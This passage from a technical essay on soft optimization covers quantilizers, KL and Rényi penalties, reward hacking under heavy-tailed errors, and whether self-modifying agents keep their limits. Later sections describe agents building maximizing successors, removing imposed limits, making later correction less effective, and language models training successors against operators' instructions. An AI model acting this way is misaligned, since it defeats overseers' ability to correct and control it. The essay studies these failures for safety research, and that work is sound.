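| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 6.92 | −13.60 |
| Draw from the reference distribution | 4.29 | 2.32 |

The quantilizer is better than the plain draw only if the world with 20 loopholes has a probability below about 14%. Choosing *q* therefore still requires probabilities, though coarser ones than a maximizer needs, because the designer has to estimate how common bad errors are but not which plans contain them.

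Jeremy Gillen proposed getting this estimate from tests. The designer first collects plans that people have rated and fits a model to them. For each plan *a*, the model gives a probability density φ over how good the plan might be. The designer then tests the model on fresh plans from the reference distribution *p*, which yields a bound *B* on how surprising the true values are on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\big[-\log \varphi(V(a) \mid a)\big] \le B$$

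Let *C* be a constant large enough to keep −log φ + *C* from ever being negative. If a rule π never multiplies a plan's probability by more than 1/*q*, Taylor's argument about hidden costs applies to surprise as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[-\log \varphi(V(a) \mid a)\big] + C \le \frac{B + C}{q}$$

The agent considers every function V that satisfies this inequality and picks the rule with the best worst-case average. A more reliable model has a smaller *B*, so the agent can optimize harder. If the tests bound the average distance between U and V instead, the best rule is always a quantilizer, as in the worst-case derivation. With Gillen's measure, the best rule sometimes also avoids the very top plans, where the estimates are noisiest.

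One reader worried that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, and might discover the dangerous level only after passing it. Gillen hoped that a limit derived from theory would be slightly less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand.

The tests themselves require an assumption about how large an undiscovered error could be, which people can't learn from clean checks. Suppose each of the thousand plans stands for a large family of plans, so that people can only check a sample, and that no plan is off by more than 110 points. If people check *n* random plans and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the average error is below about 330/*n*. Under the worst-case rule for average error, they need about 820 clean checks before quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 is better than copying the reference distribution, and about 165,000 before maximizing is best.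 If a plan could be off by 10,000 points, the 820 rises to about 75,000.

### Penalties and rare, extreme errors

Developers use the KL penalty more than any other soft rule, and its protection depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error, and studied what the penalty achieves when scores are heavy-tailed. Scores are heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*.

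They proved that, for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, some other distribution has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. The proof constructs this distribution by raising the probability of scoring above some very high *t* to *c*/*t* and changing almost nothing else, which adds about *c* to the average score. For *c* = 10, the divergence in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is as follows.

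| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding it | KL if the old chance was 1/*t*³ | KL if the old chance was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The agent can shrink the penalty toward zero by choosing rarer and more extreme outputs if the tail is heavy, but not if it is exponential. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true utility V is light-tailed, average V stays close to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though it means that optimization fails to improve true utility, not that it does great harm. They also note that such policies are only one family of high scorers, and that training may not find them.

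The penalty does much better when V and X are independent and both light-tailed. In that case, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found that tails matter in a similar way for a rule that draws from the reference distribution but keeps only draws scoring above a threshold, which amounts to a quantilizer. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, shrinking *q* towards 0 returns the average of V to its value under the reference distribution.

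The error's independence from V matters as much as its tails. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average for every value of V, and the error is never heavy-tailed. Yet selecting for ever higher scores returns the average of V to 0, because the highest scores increasingly come from mediocre options with large errors.

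To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), and tested one of them on another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for sequences that one reward model overrated. A policy that, 1% of the time, used the best sequence they found would diverge from the chatbot by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores alone don't explain why earlier experiments had found that true quality fell under optimization. They explained this by suggesting that errors and true utility are probably not independent.

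Later work supports this suspicion. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and includes a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of V. Optimization then drives V towards 0, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A designer therefore can't judge the danger from the tails alone. Maier and colleagues also point out that the designer can't measure the error's tail directly, because that would require knowing V.

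A different penalty can at least prevent the exploitation of extreme scores. In the first row of the table, the heavy-tailed case multiplies the probability of extreme outputs by ten million, which a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would not allow. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family of measures related to KL. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a fixed divergence budget prevents the proxy score from rising without limit. This result bounds U but doesn't establish whether V improves.

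Developers could instead cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passed the cap.

### When the reference distribution is a guess

The reference distribution *p* plays the role of a Bayesian prior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the formula for KL-regularized choice is Bayes' rule, with *p* as the prior and the proxy score as the evidence. If *p* rates a loophole and a good output as equally likely, the choice between them depends only on the proxy, as *GARDO* observes.

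Developers rarely have the distribution they trust. They want to stay close to what careful people do, but they use a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance because its training data isn't enough to rule it out. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people.

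The problem is worst in new situations. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on predicts near-perfect pursuit of U. No data from before E can separate the two programs. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, an ideal Bayesian predictor always leaves the longer program about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. After E, the agent can adopt the longer program's behaviour for a single payment of about 14 nats. (Cohen and Hutter's doom model has the same structure, but there it made the agent more cautious.)

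This bound doesn't depend on how much data the predictor has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from it played a teacher rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Silence counted as neutral, so it reliably received half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher managed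 this only part of the time.

GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the untrained model above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent even more often. A limit that looks strict per word can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, because silence was simple for reasons largely unrelated to its being optimal, and the result was bad rather than catastrophic.

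Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with a probability equal to the shortfall. If the true model of the people is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to how the people actually behave. The proposal relies on realizability, and nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to the reference.

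### What the limit should apply to

An agent can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the agent gives slightly less at each step than the reference policy would. Each dose looks ordinary, but over time the patient's blood glucose leaves the healthy range. The paper therefore limits divergence in the agent's *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action.

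The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

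| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

For the chatbot, penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions, because it gives a single reply. In the insulin task, a penalty on actions did no better than the reference policy, while a penalty on occupancy recovered most of what an agent trained on V would gain.

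These figures use the strength of each penalty that did best on V. A designer who can't observe V can't choose the strength this way. Under the paper's theory, the strength should be proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between U and V under the reference policy, but measuring *r* also requires some access to V. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* got better worst-case results than this method in five environments, but someone still has to supply *r*. The lower the value supplied, the more robust the agent is and the less it relies on the proxy.

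How well a soft rule protects V can depend on the training procedure as well as the penalty. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the latest version of the model in training. In theory, *k* rounds of this with a penalty of β lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/*k*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) compared the two and found similar proxy rewards, but significantly higher true reward with the resets.

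### Where the uncertainty goes

A designer who chooses softness doesn't need to know where U is wrong, but does need to know how wrong it is on average, how extreme the errors get, and whether the reference distribution is as safe as it looks. Softness is worthwhile if these things are easier to learn than where U is wrong. In a recent experiment with simulated robots, researchers tried to measure the average error.

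*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) uses a planner that starts from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. At each step, the planner makes 256 random variations on that policy's plan, scores them with a reward model learned from people's comparisons, and acts on a weighted average of them. In the standard version, the weights are those of KL-regularized choice, so the planner optimizes the learned reward harder when β is lower.

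Hard search cut true performance by up to 76%, and the usual check on a reward model did not predict the drop. The model trained on human judgements of a drawer-opening task agreed with 97% of fresh judgements, but a robot that searched hard with it never opened the drawer. People could not choose between the two clips in 55 of the 300 pairs they compared, and the planner had to rank close pairs like these. Another reward model agreed with 88% of fresh judgements on the same task, but its scores for the planner's own variations had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true value.

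Bakshi and Bose therefore measured the error on the variations themselves. Let *c* be the share of 100 pairs of variations that the reward model puts in the right order. If scores and true values follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation is

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The spread of the errors is then √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores, which determines how hard the planner can search with the best worst-case guarantee. If *c* is one half or less, the planner doesn't search at all. The method resembles Gillen's proposal, with a measured error setting the limit.

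| Drawer task | True performance | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, perfect reward model | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search, 500 simulated labels | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Measured limit, 500 simulated labels | 840 | 50 of 50 |

The measured limit prevented the failures, but the robot would have done slightly better by following the imitation policy without search. On a plate-sliding task, the limited search also fell short of the imitation policy, reaching 86% of its performance. It slightly outperformed imitation on one of the two walking tasks. On a window-opening task, where hard search was safe, the limit gave up some of the available benefit.

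Most of these tests ranked the 100 pairs by true performance, which a designer wouldn't know. When one of the authors ranked them instead, and the reward model was trained on that author's labels, the planner relied too heavily on the model and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded every time. It also succeeded in all 10 runs after a correction for the many pairs the first author couldn't decide between. But no calibration of this kind can detect a mistake that the reward model shares with the person checking it, as Bakshi and Bose point out, so the unmodelled uncertainty is now about that person's judgement rather than about the plans.

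Better information helped more than limiting the search. When Bakshi and Bose used 250 of the 500 simulated labels on behaviour that the planner had produced while searching, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. When they also penalised the remaining uncertainty, by scoring each plan as the average of five reward models minus one standard deviation, the robot reached 975 and opened the drawer every time. That agent searched as hard as before and beat the imitation policy.

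## Whether a soft optimizer would choose to stay soft

The planner in Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments could not change the limit on its search. An agent that can rewrite its program, or write another program to do its work, could remove such a limit. If it would choose to, that counts against softness as a principle, because a rule that an agent would drop after thinking about it looks more like a stopgap.

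### Approving a rule and ruling out the others

Yudkowsky calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of building another agent that uses it. Such an agent might also approve of building agents that use other rules. The entry *Reflective stability* uses that term for a stronger property, which is that the agent will build only successors that think the same way in the relevant respect. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable in this sense, because it tries to build only agents that want paperclips.

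A satisficer, which accepts any option that clears its threshold, is consistent but not stable. It would build a maximizer as readily as another satisficer, as long as it expects the result to clear the threshold.

This matters even if the agent doesn't rewrite itself completely. Arbital points out that a plan contains many places where a maximizing step is as easy to write as a milder one, since "take the top-ranked candidate" is as short an instruction as "take a random good candidate". Limiting the agent's effort doesn't help much. Like a clever and lazy person, the agent might build an AI system to do a job because that is less work than doing it directly.

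### The satisficer on the game show

Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a satisficer may have a positive reason to change. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U]$$

because wherever the two agents choose differently, the maximizer's choice has the higher expected U. (Armstrong excepts cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is the easy way to clear the threshold.

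Readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has nothing to gain from becoming a maximizer. One of them then gave a case where a satisficer would gain. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer will accept the 9 because that meets its target, so before the toss it expects only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expects 9, so the satisficer can expect to reach its target only by becoming a maximizer.

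This works because the satisficer chooses one move at a time. If it could pick a complete plan in advance and keep to it, it would plan to decline the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that far-sighted satisficers already behave like maximizers. That is true when the target is the highest value the agent can reach, as it is here. With a target of 8.5, either plan would meet it, and the choice would still depend on how the satisficer breaks ties.

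### An upper bound

Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) adds an upper bound, so the agent is designed to keep its expected U between two bounds. It won't generally turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer might exceed the upper bound.

Suppose the agent will see two numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and take one of them as its utility. Choosing at random averages 1/2, and always taking the higher number averages 2/3. Now consider a policy in between: take the higher number if both exceed 1/2, and otherwise choose at random. Its average is

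$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac56 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac{25}{48} \approx 0.52$$

(*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* gives 19/48 because of an error in the first term.) An agent whose bounds are just below and just above 25/48 can follow this policy but can't be a maximizer. Armstrong notes that this policy doesn't maximize any natural utility function.

The agent can reach the same average by becoming a maximizer with probability 1/8 and choosing at random otherwise. A companion post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, admits that the design doesn't rule out mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately bad one. In the thousand-plan example, an agent that wants an average U between 7.9 and 8.1 could take the loophole two-thirds of the time and a plan that scores 4 the rest of the time. Its average U would be 8 and its average V about −65.

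The ceiling doesn't make the agent stable either. Suppose there are three actions, worth 0, 4 and 11, one of them will disappear at random, and the agent wants an expected U strictly between 4 and 6. If it waits, it may be left with 0 and 4, and no mixture of those is above 4. So it rewrites itself beforehand to choose 4 over 0, 11 over 4, and 0 over 11, which averages exactly 5. It avoids becoming a maximizer by adopting circular preferences. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces later work on aspiration-based agents, which starts from the similar goal of making the expectation of some variable equal a target. An agent could still meet that target by gambling on the loophole, so these designs also need to restrict how it reaches the target.

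### What randomness costs the agent

An agent that wants U to be as high as possible and can edit itself has a reason to delete any randomness that lowers U, and a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice this. In the example with a thousand plans, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that treats U as accurate loses 1.98 points of U per decision by randomizing.

That argument assumes the agent chooses edits to its own program by maximizing, but a quantilizer chooses them by quantilizing, as it does any other action. MIRI made this point when it announced Taylor's work, saying that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize.

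Suppose we treat "hand the decision to a maximizer" as one more plan. It scores 10, and if its reference probability is *r*, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most 10*r*, which is negligible when *r* is 1 in 100,000 but 10% when *r* is 1%. Adding the plan to the thousand at *r* = 1%, with the others scaled down to make room, raises the total chance of the loophole from 1% to 11% and lowers average V from 6.92 to about −3.9.

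The quantilizer stays soft if delegating to maximizers is rare in the reference distribution, because it has no preference for soft successors. If the distribution gives equal weight to building a quantilizer, which scores 8.02, and building a maximizer, which scores 10, the quantilizer ranks the maximizer higher. A record of human behaviour contains no cases of a quantilizer rewriting itself, but it contains many cases of people writing programs that search for the best option.

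### An agent that plans for the worst V

The agent with an infrafunction, by contrast, judges a successor by the worst V in its set of candidates rather than by U. If the average error is at most 0.11, a maximizing successor guarantees only −100 and a quantilizing one guarantees 6.92, so the agent would lose almost 107 points by its own standard if it deleted its randomness.

That calculation covers a single decision. To stay soft over time, the agent also needs a way of updating that never gives it a reason to switch, and a theorem about infrafunctions shows that one exists. For any history the agent might reach, if its behavior in all other histories is held fixed, optimizing the updated infrafunction from that point does at least as well as optimizing any other, as judged from the start by the original infrafunction. Ordinary utility functions are a special case of infrafunctions, so the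 comparison includes becoming a plain maximizer. The theorem applies not only to the average-error belief but to any suitably continuous score that never rates a mixture of lotteries below the average of its parts. This includes the geometric average and, with finitely many options, the KL-regularized score.

The drawback is that the update depends on what the agent would have done in histories that did not occur. For each candidate V, the agent weights the value of what can still happen by the probability of the history it is in, then adds the value it would have obtained under V in the other histories. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and plan B is worth 0 under one candidate, and the values are reversed under another. The agent chooses a plan after seeing a fair coin flip, which lands heads.

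| What the agent would have done after tails | What it does after heads |
|---|---|
| Take plan B | Take plan A |
| Take plan A | Take plan B |
| Nothing that either candidate values | Choose between A and B at random |

The candidates and the evidence are the same in every row. If the agent would have taken B after tails, it has already accounted for the candidate that favours B and can now consider the other one. Updating in this way also makes an agent carry out the plan it has drawn instead of drawing again.

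An agent like this has to keep track of its whole policy, including the parts it will never use. It also gives up consequentialism, which a defender of softness can accept on Siniscalchi's view but not on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's.

Stability alone is a weak reason to favor a design, since a paperclip maximizer is stable too. An infrafunction agent whose set of candidate utility functions leaves out V will preserve that mistake just as it preserves its softness.

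### How much the bound assumes

Critics of this reply say that it assumes away most of the difficulty by relying on the belief that U and V differ by at most *e* on average. If the options are complete policies, one of them is "build a maximizer". This policy scores 10 but is worth −100, an error of 110 points. If its reference probability is *r*, it adds 110*r* to the average error. A bound of 0.11 therefore limits *r* to 0.1%, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose the policy at most 1% of the time. So whenever the bound holds, an ordinary quantilizer is already stable for practical purposes without an infrafunction. If *r* is 1%, the average error is at least 1.1, so the bound is false and protects neither agent.

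This seems right about safety, but the infrafunction still makes a difference. An ordinary quantilizer that treats U as correct still counts its softness as a loss and just has few chances to act on that, whereas the infrafunction agent doesn't count it as a loss at all.

Critics also doubt that the theorem covers the most likely way for softness to fail. The theorem concerns an agent's incentive to keep its infrafunction as observations come in. But an agent with a hard task will usually set up new optimization procedures, such as search programs or other agents, and these won't be soft unless someone makes them soft.

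Such plans also make the bound hard to establish, because a simple distribution over policies doesn't separate the ones that create optimizers from the rest. Suppose 1 policy in 10,000 creates an optimizer and these policies outscore all the others. A quantilizer will choose one of them 1% of the time if *q* = 0.01 and every time if *q* = 0.0001.

One suggested repair is to draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar policies and familiar states of the world, and to lower the worst case of any plan that crosses one. An agent could then work out that building a certain successor would cross a boundary, and avoid building it, even if nobody had estimated how often people build such successors. Infrafunctions suit this well, because each boundary adds worse candidates to the set. However, if the boundaries are around states of the world, the agent also has a reason to stop people from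 bringing about unfamiliar states. Boundaries around the agent's own policies avoid this, but then somebody has to work out the consequences of those policies in advance.

### Three draws in a row

An agent that builds only quantilizers can still lose the protection of quantilizing. Suppose the thousand plans are numbered 000 to 999 from highest score to lowest, so that 000 is the loophole, 001 to 099 score 8, and the rest score 4. The agent chooses a plan one digit at a time, and at each step all ten digits are equally likely under the reference distribution.

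With *q* = 0.1, the agent takes the best of the ten digits each time, so it picks 0 three times and reaches the loophole with certainty. Each draw narrows the options by a factor of ten (log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits). Three draws narrow them by a factor of 1,000 (about 10 bits), which is enough to single out one plan in a thousand.

The agent could keep the combined ratio at ten by using *q* ≈ 0.46 for each digit. That brings the probability of the loophole back down to 1%, but average V is only 3.8, which is worse than the 4.29 from copying the reference distribution. The first digit matters most in this example, and the agent gets it right only 22% of the time. Using *q* = 0.1 for the first digit and drawing the other two from the reference distribution gives 6.92, the same as quantilizing once over complete plans.

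The agent therefore has to look at the whole sequence of decisions to know where to use its allowance. This need not be impractical, because an algorithm can find the best policy of this kind in polynomial time when the decision process is finite and the hidden penalties add up over time.

Successors raise the same problem. Suppose the agent chooses the first digit and leaves the second to a new quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, which leaves the third to another. Each is as soft as the agent that built it, but together they choose the loophole. Arbital suggests that building a system with the same degree of mildness could itself count as mild. This example shows that doing so is safe only if a single limit applies to the total optimization across all generations.

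### Why the agent is soft

Whether softness would last depends mostly on where it comes from.

An agent that is soft because of its own uncertainty will keep its decision rule, but it may not stay soft. In the thousand-plan example, the worst-case planner goes back to maximizing once it thinks the average error is below 0.002. If it learns that U is more accurate than it thought, it will approve of a successor that optimizes harder, and it will be right to do so if the evidence is good. It stays soft indefinitely only if no evidence could show where U goes wrong. Under the strict form of the average-error belief, U is permanently corrupted in this way, which is a strong assumption about a proxy that people can test.

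Softness is more likely to last if it is part of the agent's values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would kill people after taking it. Agents with many different sets of values would protect them in the same way, and those values could include a dislike of hard optimization. Suppose an agent values U but subtracts 3 points from any choice it makes by maximizing. Maximizing is then worth 7 to it and quantilizing 8.02, so it has no reason to switch to maximizing.

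But the value has to cover other agents' choices too. If the 3 points apply only to the agent's own choices, building a separate maximizer is still worth 10. The agent also has to care about the value, not just have been shaped by it in training. With β = 1, an agent that cares about the KL penalty scores its own rule at 5.9 and a rule of always taking the loophole at 3.1. An agent that was trained with the same penalty but values only U has no such reason to stay as it is.

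*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the same gap for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. A corrigible agent is of little use if it replaces itself with a more capable one that resists correction. The paper lets the agent reject updates to itself and to every agent descended from it, which removes its disincentive to make those agents corrigible. A penalty then discourages it from creating incorrigible ones. The analysis assumes a known set of actions that create the wrong kind of agent. A similar penalty for softness would need a way to recognize a hard optimizer before anyone runs it, which may be difficult when creating one is a single step in a long plan.

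Recent experiments with language models suggest that some values survive self-modification better than others. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which six models repeatedly revised themselves. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs, from the first version onwards, even after more than 100 changes. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents started with different values. When they could revise these values every round, the spread in their scores on one benchmark shrank to about a third. Agents that started with openness, one of the better-performing values, scored lower when they could revise it than when it stayed fixed, while agents that started with conservation scored higher. Neither experiment involved mild optimization, but a preference for moderation that developers gave to one particular agent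 would probably resemble the values that faded more than the ones every model shared.

What a model passes on may also depend on what it identifies with. In the experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models could influence the training of a successor. Models that identified with their particular weights or with the running instance followed the operator's wishes about 85% of the time. Models that identified with their model family, their goal or their preferences could see the successor as another self, and 43% to 48% of the time they trained it as their own continuation, against the operator's instruction. This tendency might help softness survive in an agent that considered moderation part of its identity, but an agent that identified with the goal of raising U would have a motive to pass on the goal without the limit.

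Softness is least likely to last when a designer imposes it on an agent that values U. It lasts only while the agent can't remove it, or while the agent's decision rule makes removal unlikely, as a quantilizer's does when the reference distribution is good. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that controls which self-edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while making later correction less effective. Such an agent could keep producing acceptable plans while making it harder for anyone to restore a limit it had removed.

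The designer also can't rely on inspecting the first successor. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs pairs of cases with the same initial agent, the same initial tests and the same first successor. In one case the successor improves further, while in the other the validation rule rejects its next change. No measurement from the first step can distinguish the two cases. The proof concerns performance improvements and allows unrestricted updates, but a designer checking for softness faces the same problem, since a first successor that keeps the limit may build a second one that doesn't.
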